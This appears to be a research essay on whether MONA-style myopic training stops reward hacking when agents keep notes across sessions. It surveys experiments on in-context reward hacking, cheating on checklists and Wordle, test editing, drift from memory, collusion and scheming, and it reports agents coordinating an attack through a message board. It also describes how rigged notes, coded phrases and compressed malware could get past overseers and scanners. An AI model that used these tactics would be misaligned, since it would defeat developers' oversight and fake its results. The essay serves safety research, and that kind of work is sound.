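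The earlier example with the honest and rigged notes shows how strong this effect has to be. The overseer's own judgement gives the honest note 0.8 and the rigged note 0.7. Suppose the overseer adds the copy's average score, multiplied by a weight $w$. The copy earns 0.5 after an honest note. After a rigged note it falls for the trick with probability $f$ and earns 1.0, and otherwise earns 0.5. Training favours the rigged note when

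$$0.7+w(0.5+0.5f)>0.8+0.5w,\quad\text{that is,}\quad wf>0.2$$

With a weight of 1, a copy does harm if it falls for the note one time in four, but not if it falls for it one time in ten. During training, however, the agent can learn to raise $f$ past the threshold, because rigged notes with more persuasive wording earn more. Updating the copy along with the agent would make things worse, because the copy would learn to read notes the way the agent does, making private codes possible again.

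Running a copy is still a good way to look for problems. The developer can read what the copy did and decide whether to block the note or stop the training, as long as the score is not used in the reward. Discarding the notes that fail and training on the rest would restore the incentive, because training would then select for notes that pass the check.

Many memory systems, including Yan and colleagues' *Memory-R1*, use rewards from the unsafe end of the table. *Fine-Mem* (2026) combines questions about the passage the agent has just processed with a method that spreads the final reward back over individual steps. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule out step rewards that developers reverse-engineer from outcomes. *Learning to Remember* (2026) uses the real outcome directly. Every session that writes to memory receives the average score on the questions from the same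 trajectory, plus half the share of its tool calls that were valid. Only the part for valid tool calls would be allowed under MONA.

### Foreseeing the result but not the route

An overseer can also approve the first step of a hack without running anything, if they forecast well enough to foresee the good result but not the bad way of reaching it. Filan raised this problem in his interview with Lindner, building on the researcher Richard Ngo's case against myopic training. He gave the example of an AI that sets up a corporate structure that would eventually make large profits, for reasons the overseer would reject if they knew them.

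Lindner agreed that this would defeat MONA but thought it unlikely, because people usually predict a result by imagining the steps that lead to it. Someone who forecasts well should therefore tend to notice when those steps are bad. Lindner accepted prediction markets as an exception.

Filan then offered another exception, which seems to me the more serious one for notes, so it deserves a closer look.

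The AI might create something that pursues a goal on its behalf, such as a computer program, a company or a person given instructions. The overseer can check that the goal is right and correctly predict success, even if it cannot work out how the program, company or person will achieve the goal. Lindner replied that such an overseer in effect gives the outcome reward early, by approving of anything that optimizes for the outcome.

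This case is common with notes. A note telling the next session to get the test score to 100% before doing anything else gives a capable agent a goal. The overseer may correctly expect the next session to succeed but not foresee that it will do so by editing the tests. Filan considered forbidding the overseer to approve the creation of further optimizers, but pointed out that they are hard to recognize, since even talking to a friend creates one in a sense. Applied to notes, such a rule would exclude almost every to-do list. It would be more practical for the overseer to approve a goal only as far as it can describe an acceptable way to reach it.

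In Camera Dropbox, approval came from a policy that would never exploit a blocked camera, which shows how an overseer's ignorance can make MONA safer. An overseer that gets better at predicting scores could therefore make MONA less safe, unless it also gets better at understanding how the agent achieves those scores.

### Approvers that learn from data

People cannot read every note if an agent saves thousands of them, so a developer will probably want to train an automatic approver. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. The approver consisted of two simple classifiers, which learned from recorded situations and moves. One estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of the hack, and the approval was the difference:

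$$r^A=\hat p_{\text{intended}}-\hat p_{\text{hack}}$$

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approver | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results the original team released, and only the last is a new run. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. If each step is one move on the grid, the agent had time for only about thirty full-length episodes.

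Little can be concluded from this result, because an agent that seldom manages to push one box into the hole is unlikely to block a camera and push in two. Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, and that longer training could lead to either competence or hacking. Most configurations also had only one run. Because one classifier learned to recognize the hack, the experiment didn't test the situation MONA is designed for, in which nobody can recognize it.

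In the same grid, Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA avoided the hack better with no approval than with very noisy approval. Without approval, however, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

*All-in-One Memory* (2026) trains a language model as an approver for memory operations. The approver reads a complete trajectory, the correct answer and the evidence for that answer, then scores every operation. Giving the approver the correct answer does not violate the second premise, because the agent's actions don't affect that answer. Giving it the complete trajectory does violate the premise, because the score for an early write can then reflect what the agent did later. A developer could fix this by ending the trajectory immediately after the write, though in real use nobody would know the later question or its answer.

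Retraining the approver on how its approved notes turned out would make the same mistake more slowly. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post proposed a similar setup, in which a weaker, trusted model judges a stronger model's advice while learning from the results. The reply was that a weaker model trained to solve the task would learn to accept all the advice and would no longer constrain the stronger one.

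### A note means what its reader takes it to mean

The overseer approves a note based on its own reading, but the later session acts on a different reading. If "tests done" has come to signal weak tests, as in the earlier example, an overseer who takes the phrase at face value will approve the note without understanding what it means to the later session.

MONA partly addresses this by not rewarding the agent for inventing such a code. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to send malware while a scanner checks its outgoing code. Under ordinary RL, it might learn to compress the malware so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compression earns no extra reward unless it makes the step look better to the overseer, and this holds even if the overseer has never thought about compression. For the same reason, a coded phrase in a note earns no extra reward, although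 one could still arise by accident.

The overseer can also insist on notes that a person can follow. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post recommended telling human raters to value understandability as well as progress. A leap that the rater can't follow would then score worse than several steps that each make sense, even if the leap is correct. The commenter also suggested having AI debaters argue about each step until the human is convinced. One debater could then object that a step that looks irrelevant might contain a hidden message.

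Applied to notes, this would discourage unexplained abbreviations and strange formatting, but it would do less to prevent slanted content. The slanted summaries in Loan Application were easy to read, and only the nationality swap confirmed the bias. An overseer could run such a swap for a characteristic it has already identified as a concern, but not for every detail a note might convey.

### Harmless entries in a harmful memory

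Suppose an agent records in one note that the grading script reads its expected outputs from a certain file, and in another that the agent's account can write to that file. Each note is useful for debugging, but a later session that reads both would know how to fake its grade.

An overseer who scores notes one at a time will miss dangers that arise only when notes are combined. In Wang and colleagues' *Mem-α*, a model marks the content of each memory operation as valid or invalid, and the reward is the share that are valid, so two valid entries that are dangerous together still get the full score. Checking combinations quickly becomes impractical. In *Memory-R1*, the model that answers questions receives 60 candidate memories for each one, which form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three.

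An overseer who judges each entry in isolation can also miss information that a change deletes. Yan and colleagues describe a user who adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. An untrained memory manager treats the second adoption as contradicting the first, deletes the entry about Buddy and adds one about Scout. The new entry is true, so an overseer who sees only that entry would have no reason to object.

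The natural reply is to approve the whole memory after each change. MONA allows this, because the changed memory is part of the state that the write immediately produces. If $V(m)$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful and safe memory $m$ is, the approval for a change could be

$$r^A_i=V(m_i)-V(m_{i-1})$$

In the example, the first note about the grading script might earn a little approval, and the second would lose approval because it completes the recipe. A later session could then earn approval by deleting either note. Approving deletions does not encourage the agent to leave problems to clean up later, because the session that leaves a problem gets no credit for the repair.

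*DeltaMem* already makes this kind of judgement when it compares a memory with a reference memory. Approving the whole memory is most realistic when the memory is short. *Mem-α* includes a summary of at most 512 tokens, which the agent must rewrite in full whenever it changes anything. An overseer can read all of it. With a large store, the overseer would have to judge the sets of entries that a later session is likely to retrieve. The overseer could still overlook a recipe whose missing ingredient is in the project's files.

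### An overseer who has read the earlier notes

Approving the whole memory exposes the overseer to everything the agent has written before, and an AI overseer might know the project mainly through those notes. Suppose it starts with even odds that the payment code is reliable and doubles them each time it reads a note calling the code reliable. After five such notes, the odds are 32 to 1, or about 97%. If the last four notes copied the first, the evidence supports only 2 to 1, or about 67%. The overseer still believes the higher figure, so it will approve a sixth note that recommends skipping the payment tests.

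The second premise still holds, because approval depends on the past and not on what happens in later sessions. MONA also gives the agent no reason to plant the bias, since later approvals don't add to the reward for a note. However, once a bias exists, the agent can exploit it in one step. The agent can also address a single note to the overseer, for instance by claiming that someone has already checked the memory.

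Lindner hopes that people will correct systematic biases in their approval when someone points them out, and told Filan that this might be a crux. A bias is harder to correct if the record the overseer consults consists of the notes that created it.

In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, Shah suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. In his example, an agent is booking a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu", the agent lands on the wrong page, but the overseer sees the history and should approve going back. For a note, the immediate result is the saved file. The overseer can check whether the agent overwrote another entry or pushed an important line past the loading limit. The overseer must not see how any reader responds to the note, so the step has to end before another session opens it.

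Another commenter suggested letting the overseer undo an action after seeing its result. It is difficult to undo sending an email, but easy to undo a change to a text file if no session has read the file yet.

Shah's suggestion relies on the history to correct mistakes, but for an agent with memory, the history includes the notes that may have caused them. The overseer should therefore see original records, such as test results, and form a view from those before reading the agent's account. A developer could also bring in an overseer who has never read the notes. Lindner similarly argued that if a chemical clouded the overseer's judgement, an overseer who watched a simulation of themselves taking it and then approving would be more sceptical than one who had already taken it.

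A fresh overseer knows less about the project and will forecast less well, so it may be better suited to occasional audits than to scoring every note. By the time of an audit, later sessions will have used many of the notes, and the notes' effects will be visible. The auditor can delete a bad note or correct the regular overseer's beliefs, but changing the rewards for old notes would make those rewards depend on outcomes again.

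## Learning from notes while the weights stay fixed

An overseer's approval changes an agent only during training. After release, the agent's weights stay fixed, but it keeps writing and reading notes, and each new note can change what it does next. Even if MONA's training went perfectly, the agent might still learn from its notes that weak tests lead to high scores. Whether that counts as learning a long-term strategy "without outcome reward" depends on what the phrase means.

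### Three meanings of "without outcome reward"

In the weakest sense, nobody uses results to update the weights. This is true of any released agent with fixed weights, including a coding agent that sees its test score at the end of each session and writes it down. Results still guide such an agent through the text it writes.

Under a stronger definition, the notes contain no results. Even then, an agent that saw its score during the session can pass the lesson to the next session by storing the advice "keep the tests short" without the score.

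In the strictest sense, no information about results reaches the agent. If two copies of a project differ only in their grading scripts, one of which accepts trivial tests while the other rejects them, nothing the agent reads depends on which script is running. It must therefore behave the same way in both copies, apart from chance, so it cannot have learned to exploit the lenient script. It might still write trivial tests in both, because it already knew that graders are often lenient or because it has goals of its own, but it has not learned from its notes what works. The strict sense also excludes indirect information, such as when software deletes the notes that preceded bad sessions, because the remaining notes then reflect results even though none of them mentions a score.

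### How an agent learns from its own record

*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a cycle in which an agent reads a stored entry that fits its task, acts on it, and then uses the feedback to update the store. With fixed weights, its behaviour at time $t$ is

$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\sum_{c\in M_t}\mu(c\mid s,M_t)\;p(a\mid s,c)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $M_t$ is the set of stored entries, $\mu$ is the probability of retrieving entry $c$, and $p$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ after reading that entry. Training changes $p$, which then stays fixed after release. $M_t$ still changes with every session, and the agent's behaviour changes with it.

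Suppose the coding agent's notes list how it tested each finished project and how its code scored. Two projects with thorough tests scored 0.5, and one tested on three simple inputs scored 1.0. At the start of the next project, the model reads the list, infers that short tests lead to high scores, and writes trivial ones. Its code passes them in the following session, and the model adds another entry that makes the pattern clearer. The agent has now adopted the hack that ordinary RL taught in Test-driven Development, although its weights haven't changed.

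The record made this possible by putting the code's score next to the earlier choice of tests. If each entry listed only the score a session earned for its own work, thorough tests would look better (0.8 versus 0.7 in the earlier example). The layout of a log can therefore determine how far ahead an agent learns to plan, much as the optimization horizon does in training.

The agent must also be inclined to act on what it reads about scores, and MONA's training could encourage this. MONA rewards the reading step based on that step's own score, so if following well-scored advice raises the score, training reinforces the habit. In the writing step, approval would discourage a rigged note even when the record recommends one, as long as the overseer rates that note lower. A developer could therefore include such records in MONA's training to teach the agent to disregard them when it writes. Nobody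 appears to have tried this.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that myopic training does not prevent long-term behaviour. They note that language models trained to predict one word at a time can still produce coherent paragraphs, and cite Ngo's concern that a model might learn to optimize within its context.

### Reward hacking within a single context

Researchers first studied this kind of learning in agents that see their earlier attempts in one continuous context. In-context reward hacking is reward hacking that a model learns from feedback in the text it reads, without changes to its weights.

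McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, told models that an expensive training run was already under way and asked them to confirm that every item on its launch checklist was done. Some items were the model's own responsibility and were unfinished. The model earned 1 if it reported the checklist as complete and −1 if it did not, so only cheating earned a high reward. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to do better and tried again.

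GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 separate attempts, but it cheated in 2% of the runs with reflection. Zero in 10,000 suggests a true rate below about 0.03%, so ten independent attempts should produce cheating less than 0.3% of the time. The feedback therefore did more than give the model extra chances. In three stronger models, the cheating rate rose from nearly zero to as much as 97% with reflection.

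This shows that a model can learn a hack from its own record, but the researchers made the hack unusually easy to find. No honest answer earned a good score, and they prompted the model to think about how to improve its reward. The hack also worked within one attempt, so reflection helped the model discover it but wasn't needed to carry it out. In a harder task, where the model had to edit its own reward function, reflection alone never led to success.

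Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts can make a hack it found in context persist without that context. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on successful attempts it had reached through reflection. In two of three runs, the resulting model occasionally edited its reward function without reflecting first. Models trained on data from single attempts never did this, though the experiment was small.

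The feedback can also come from the model itself. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), the same language model revised essays under one prompt and graded them under another. As the revisions continued, its scores diverged from those of human raters who used the same criteria. Earlier work on feedback loops by Alexander Pan and colleagues looked at harmful side effects instead.

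Newer models still have this problem. *COBALT* (2026) tested coding models that received feedback from faulty test cases. The models could not change the tests, but they often changed their code to fit the faulty feedback. Training on deliberately corrupted feedback reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

### Selection among notes

An agent can end up following notes that lead to high scores without reasoning about scores, if some other process selects the notes. Software might rank entries by past success, a developer might delete the ones that preceded failures, or the agent might copy old entries that seemed to work.

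In the running example, a session earns 0.5 after an honest note and 1.0 after a rigged one. Suppose that after each round, the software copies notes in proportion to these scores. If a fraction $q$ of the notes is rigged, the next round's fraction is

$$q'=\frac{1.0\,q}{1.0\,q+0.5\,(1-q)}$$

The odds of drawing a rigged note double every round. If 1% of the notes start out rigged, 56% are rigged after seven rounds and 91% after ten. Each note has received credit for the next session's reward, even though nobody has computed a gradient. This breaks the third premise of the argument for MONA, that no other process credits the note for later results.

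MONA can make rigged notes rarer at the start, but halving their initial share delays their takeover by only one round. But selection can spread only what the agent has already written, so it would produce an elaborate scheme only if the agent kept writing new variations on the notes that survived. Each note is also tested less often when the memory covers many different projects.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares selection and persistent text with training as ways of optimizing a system. Picking the best of $n$ answers can shift a model's behaviour only by a limited amount, which grows slowly with $n$. Limiting a note's length provides no comparable guarantee, because one line can change behaviour a great deal. In one case Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of a system's explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt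 had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at finding defects.

If agents grade their own work, selection can spread honest mistakes as well as hacks. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* analyses a memory that retrieves each entry with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is the entry's stored score and $T$ controls how strongly retrieval favours high scores. Suppose $T=0.5$ and the memory holds 90 correct entries that score 1 and 10 wrong entries that score 0. The wrong entries then make up 1.5% of retrievals, but this rises to 6.9% if the agent overrates them at 0.8. Even when retrieval ignores the scores, an agent that can see them may trust the overrated entries more.

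In tests on writing database queries, an agent with self-graded memory got 54.0% right, compared with 52.4% for the same agent without memory. Correcting the inflated scores raised the first figure to 56.9%. Self-graded memory still helped on average, but the inflated scores removed more than half of the possible gain.

Stricter selection can help considerably. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared ways of choosing which past runs a driving agent stores. When the agent stored every run or filtered loosely, it fell further behind an agent whose memory contained only correct examples. With strict filtering, it started slowly but overtook that agent after about 2,000 runs. The benefit depends on the filter recognizing good work, since a filter that mistakes a rigged note for good work would favour it.

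A filter can also go out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied an archive of programs, not notes, in which language models repeatedly edited code that checks permissions. Some programs saved time by reusing an earlier permission decision, which was safe until the researchers introduced a new way to revoke permission. In 22 of 48 histories, selection by old scores kept an unsafe program in use, although the archive always contained a correct alternative. When the researchers retested the archive and continued from the new scores, the original tests found no unsafe programs, but independent tests still found three. An old note with a good record could likewise keep influencing the agent after the project has changed.

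### Behaviour that drifts as memory accumulates

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how ordinary experience changes an agent's later choices. They let a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of software tasks, then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests before it had these strategies and 54.4% with them in its context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The strategies came from legitimate software work, so the agent had not learned that harmful code earns reward. It seems more likely that the strategies encouraged it to complete whatever task it was given.

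Their other test comes closer to reward hacking. The researchers wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a set of past actions, the feedback on them and a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose an action that had gone well before but was wrong for the new request. Without the memories, no model made an unsafe choice. In one example, reassurance had gone well in the past, and a medical agent told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply.

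The researchers wrote those memories by hand, so the 40 cases show how models use a misleading record, but not how often an agent would create one. In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent created its own record over 100 rounds. It behaved safely until around round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. One lucky result can therefore change an agent's behaviour abruptly, whereas a policy-gradient update usually changes it only slightly.

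*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong et al., 2025) found a slower change in agents that could solve mathematics problems with or without a coding tool. Agents lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for working without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agents first solved up to five easy problems, with their choices and rewards added to the prompt, and then attempted hard ones. One model trained to use the tool used it on 57.3% of hard problems when it had no history and on 17.2% after five easy problems. Its accuracy on the hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

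The researchers describe this as a shift towards self-interested strategies, but the agent's own score fell too. Under the stated scoring rules, its average result on a hard problem dropped from about 2.5 points to 2.0. Skipping the tool made sense on easy problems, where the tool would have had to raise the chance of a correct answer by 42 percentage points to justify using it. On hard problems, an increase of 10 percentage points would have been enough, but the agent carried over its habit of skipping the tool.

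*ANCHOR* (2026) formalizes reward hacking through memory as a policy that maximizes a flawed reward given its memory. The mathematics experiment shows that this description can be too strong, because an agent may follow its record without maximizing anything, and may do so to its own detriment.

Han and colleagues also let eight agents read a shared history of who had colluded in a game and how much each had earned. Collusion was profitable only if enough agents took part. When two or four were enough, early successes made collusion more common in later rounds. In one run with a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight. When six or eight were needed, early failures made collusion less common, often reducing it to nearly zero. Both patterns are what one would expect if the agents were learning from results.

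In Roth, Samanta and colleagues' *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered every game. They could cheat by reading the answer in a hidden file. Three models sometimes did so, usually after several games, and once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Roth and colleagues describe hacking as "addictive," but the repetition alone does not show that memory caused it. If a model cheated in 90% of games in one run out of five and never cheated in the other runs, it would cheat in 18% of games overall and 90% of games after a first offence, even without memory. Remembering where the file is would also make cheating easier the next time. Comparing these results with runs where the memory is erased between games would help separate these explanations.

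### Drift without any scores

Behaviour can also change when the notes contain no information about success. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) first ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from an employee of Enron, an energy company nearing collapse. Safety violations accumulated, but they also accumulated for an assistant without memory, because the messages became more sensitive. A rising count over time is therefore weak evidence that memory causes violations.

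To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved the memory at several lengths and asked the same fixed questions each time. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the agent gave an unsafe answer with memory, the same model gave a safe one without it, and the unsafe content could be traced to the memory. Such violations became more common as memory grew. Shuffling the order of the messages made little difference, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order. The measure leaves out cases where memory made an answer safer, so it does not capture the net effect of memory on safety.

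Many of these failures were simple confusions, and nothing had rewarded the agents for being careless. In one, a summary combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a general range. The agent then promised a third employee £20,000. In another, an agent saved a workflow for checking a server's health, then exposed passwords by following it in a later session.

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control by comparing one kind of memory with another. They stored a user's preferences, such as impatience or a wish to save money, then gave the agent tasks where those preferences did not apply. Across eight models, the agents chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memory was neutral. The change was caused by the content of the memory rather than the presence of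 extra text.

These experiments differ in what the agents could learn about results and in what they went on to do.

| Experiment | What the memory contained about results | Control | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKee-Reid and colleagues, checklist | Reward after each attempt | Separate attempts without memory | Found a hack that works in one attempt |
| Shao and colleagues, coding | Strategies distilled from past attempts | Same agent without memory | Refused fewer harmful requests |
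| Shao and colleagues, 40 cases | Feedback on past actions | Same models without memory | Repeated a single shortcut |
| Han and colleagues, mathematics | Reward for each choice | Same agents with no history | Carried a habit over to harder problems |
| Han and colleagues, collusion | Everyone's choices and rewards | First round, before any history | Repeated or abandoned one choice |
| Roth and colleagues, Wordle | Wins and losses | None matched to this test | Repeated a single hack |
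| Al-Tawaha and colleagues, office tasks | No scores | Same model without memory | Made more unsafe mistakes |
| Dabas and colleagues, tool use | User preferences, no scores | Neutral memory | Chose worse settings |

None of these studies shows an agent learning from its notes to sacrifice something in one session for a reward in a later one. The agents with scores mostly repeated an action that had already been rewarded, and those without scores drifted in ways that brought them no reward. The evidence therefore supports the claim that in-context reward hacking can occur with fixed weights, but not yet that it can produce the kind of multi-step strategy MONA is meant to prevent.

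None of the tasks required such a strategy, so this does not show that agents cannot learn one. A direct test would use an action that, like the rigged note, lowers the current session's score and raises a later one. One group of agents would keep a record linking the two scores, another would record each session's score separately, and a third would keep neutral notes. If only the first group learned to take the action, the record of delayed results would be the cause.

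Agents can carry out long plans through shared text. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on the company Hugging Face in 2026. The incident doesn't show whether they learned to do this from the messages or during training.

### How far MONA's limits excuse it

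Defenders of MONA can reply that none of this counts against the method, because Farquhar and colleagues claim to remove an incentive from reinforcement learning, and an agent with fixed weights is no longer undergoing reinforcement learning. An agent trained with ordinary RL would also read its notes after release. It might exploit them more readily because its training had already rewarded long schemes, but nobody has compared it with a MONA-trained agent.

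The reply is correct about the theorem, but a developer needs the released system to be safe. If the system's notes link early choices to later scores, or its software keeps the notes that preceded success, the system can learn from the delayed results that MONA kept out of training. The distinction is also less clear when notes persist during training, because the agent can adapt through its notes between weight updates. MONA will then train it on whatever situations those notes helped create.

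### Remedies and their costs

Keeping scores out of memory blocks the most direct way for an agent to learn from its notes how to score well. To block less direct ways, the developer would also have to remove results from error messages, user reactions and the agent's own advice, or hide them from the session that writes the notes. But a coding agent that never learns whether its program works will be of little use. It is more practical to let the agent record facts about the project, such as a command that failed, but not which testing strategy led to the best grade. This distinction is hard to enforce because "this test always fails" is both a fact and a hint about how to score well.

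Clearing the memory regularly limits how long a learned hack can last. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of discovering a hack in each session and uses it in every session after that. If the developer clears the notes every 100 sessions, the hack affects about 57% of sessions on average. Clearing them every 10 sessions reduces this to about 9%. But the agent then loses its useful notes ten times as often, and has to rediscover the build commands and preferences they contained.

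The reset must cover everything through which the lesson could return. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that influences later behaviour from one that the agent writes back into a new lesson. Once the agent has written the error into a new lesson, deleting the original note is not enough. Removing the memory tool may not be enough either. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) removed the tool from agents they had prompted to pursue harmful goals. The agents used ordinary files instead, and a later session still carried out the goal in 11% of runs.

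An easier option is to tell the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision. Shao and colleagues found that this reduced unsafe choices in their 40 cases only from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original 99.4%.

Developers can also filter what the agent retrieves. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved notes before the agent answers, and it caught at least 97% of violations in held-out tests. It looks for signs such as a note about the wrong person, so it may be better at catching leaked details than plausible advice that sets up a hack. A monitor that catches nearly every violation can also interrupt many harmless answers, which would make the memory less useful.

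The remedy closest to MONA for selection among notes is to have an overseer decide which notes to keep before anyone sees what they lead to, so that later scores cannot influence the choice. This would give up the advantage of strict filtering in the driving experiment, where the memory improved because the filter could compare past actions with correct ones. A developer could recover part of that advantage by checking notes for accuracy, for example by rerunning a build command that a note recommends. Such a check would not reward a note for raising a later session's score.

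## Agents that plan ahead for goals of their own

An agent might also write notes to pursue a long-term goal it already has, regardless of what those notes record about past scores. The argument for MONA assumes that an agent's behaviour follows what training reinforced. That assumption can fail when an agent learns from a record of its results, but it can also fail when an agent picks up a goal that spans many sessions. Such a goal could come from the agent's pretraining text, from the approval it receives, or from drawing the wrong lesson from its training. MONA never rewards the agent for setting up later success, but an agent with such a goal may do so anyway.

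### Thinking ahead without later reward

People call a model short-sighted for several reasons. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a blog post that GPT-4 mostly drafted for its author, distinguishes whether a model thinks about the future, whether it values later results, and whether it takes the effects of its own choices into account. A language model learning to predict text has to think ahead, even though training scores each prediction on a single word. For example, working out how the opponent will respond several moves later helps the model predict the next move in a recorded chess game.

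MONA also requires agents to think ahead. If an overseer approves notes based on how useful they are, an agent earns more approval when it can work out what the next session will need. One-step training therefore teaches the agent to plan across sessions, but doesn't reward it for how those plans turn out.

Removing this skill would probably make the agent much less capable. The blog post describes informal experiments at the AI company Conjecture. Researchers there changed four language models so that training could no longer adjust how they process earlier words to help with later ones. The smallest model, with 117 million weights, performed almost as well as an ordinary model of the same size. The gap grew as the models approached 1.5 billion weights, though the post gives no figures.

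Even an agent that values only its present reward could have a reason to prepare for later sessions. In Krueger and colleagues' test problem, cooperating raises the reward only on the next step. The agent might reason that it probably made the same choice on the previous step, so cooperating now would be a sign that it cooperated then and that its present reward will be higher. The blog post calls this kind of motive "acausal trade". It should be weaker in an agent with a notes file, because the agent reads what its earlier self left before it decides what to write.

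### Where a long-range goal could come from

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, gives an unusually well-traced example of a habit from pretraining. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes reminded itself of instructions that nobody had given it, such as to avoid supporting animal welfare concerns. The instructions came from a fictional scenario in an earlier Anthropic experiment. About 150,000 published transcripts of that experiment had ended up in the model's pretraining data without the prompts that explained the fiction.

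Anthropic largely removed the habit by training the model on better responses to the same prompts. Small follow-up experiments suggested that the transcripts had not affected the model's behaviour more broadly. The example shows that a model can learn a pattern of behaviour from pretraining rather than from reward, but this pattern was narrow and did not amount to a lasting goal.

Approval could produce a lasting goal more directly. MONA's overseer rewards an action for what it is likely to contribute to the project. The agent could learn to do what the overseer approves of, or it could learn to pursue the project's success as its own goal. In either case it would write the same notes, as long as its judgment of what helps the project matches the overseer's.

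The difference shows when the agent's goal conflicts with approval, as it might over the rigged note. An agent that wanted high test scores would write the note and lose 0.1 in approval, and training would gradually change its behavior. This correction works only if such conflicts come up during training and the agent acts on its goal when they do.

*Scheming AIs* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) examines goals that extend beyond the episode, which it defines as the period over which training pressures a model to optimize. This may differ from what the developer calls an episode. Under MONA that period is a single step, so wanting the next session's code to pass its tests is a goal beyond the episode. Under ordinary RL with two-session episodes, the same goal would fall within the episode.

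Carlsmith describes two ways such goals could arise. The simpler one is that goals have no time limits by default. A model trained on day-long tasks may learn the goal of producing working software, and nothing in its training limits that goal to a single day. The other is that training happens to produce a far-reaching goal that motivates the model to score well, perhaps so that it can pursue the goal after release, and the high scores then reinforce the goal.

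In either case, a model that understood its situation could write the honest note throughout training while its goals still favored the rigged one, so approval would have nothing to correct. Carlsmith's subjective estimate was a roughly 25% chance that ordinary training methods would produce a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, provided the model is goal-directed and sophisticated enough to do so. His estimate was not specific to one-step training.

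### Ngo's case against one-step training

Farquhar and colleagues say their concern about agents with plans of their own comes largely from discussions such as Richard Ngo's *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. Ngo argued in 2020 that one-step training makes reinforcement learning much harder and has no clear safety benefit. The main argument has four premises.

1. An agent trained one step at a time can be good at long tasks only if its overseer can predict how much each action will help.
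2. If the overseer predicts well, planning ahead earns high scores under one-step training just as it does under ordinary RL.
3. To predict well, the overseer must imagine the agent's later actions, and these can mislead the overseer even in imagination.
4. If the overseer's predictions are too vague for that to happen, they are also too vague to train a competitive agent.

The first premise is the least controversial. If an agent sends an email, an overseer in ordinary RL can wait for the recipient's response before rewarding the agent, while an overseer in one-step training has to judge the email immediately. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the MONA paper, suggested in reply to Ngo that the overseer could look at the whole episode before scoring each action. Ngo answered that this would restore the incentive for multi-step manipulation. MONA rules out scoring actions this way.

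Ngo supports the second premise with a mathematical equivalence. Let $M(s,a)$ be the score that one-step training gives action $a$ in state $s$. An ordinary RL agent has the same optimal behaviour if its reward is

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the last term is the best score available there, discounted by $\gamma$.

The formula subtracts in advance the value of every opportunity the agent creates. In the running example, the best available score in the second session is 0.5 after an honest note and 1.0 after a rigged one. Without discounting, the formula turns the approvals of 0.8 and 0.7 into $0.8-0.5=0.3$ for the honest note and $0.7-1.0=-0.3$ for the rigged one. When ordinary RL adds the second session's reward, the totals are 0.8 and 0.7, the same as under MONA.

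This shows that looking one step ahead is not what makes an agent safe, since ordinary RL with a suitable reward would favour the same notes. But to calculate that reward, the developer would have to know in advance how much the hack in the rigged note will earn in the next session. MONA only needs the overseer to prefer the honest note, even slightly. A commenter on Ngo's post raised a different objection, that every policy, even a random one, is optimal for some reward, so the equivalence reveals little about which policies are dangerous.

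For the third premise, Ngo imagines an AI that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time. It plans to fill the book with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book in detail, is persuaded by the propaganda and gives the paragraph a higher score. Training then reinforces the plan to manipulate the overseer, although the AI has written only one paragraph.

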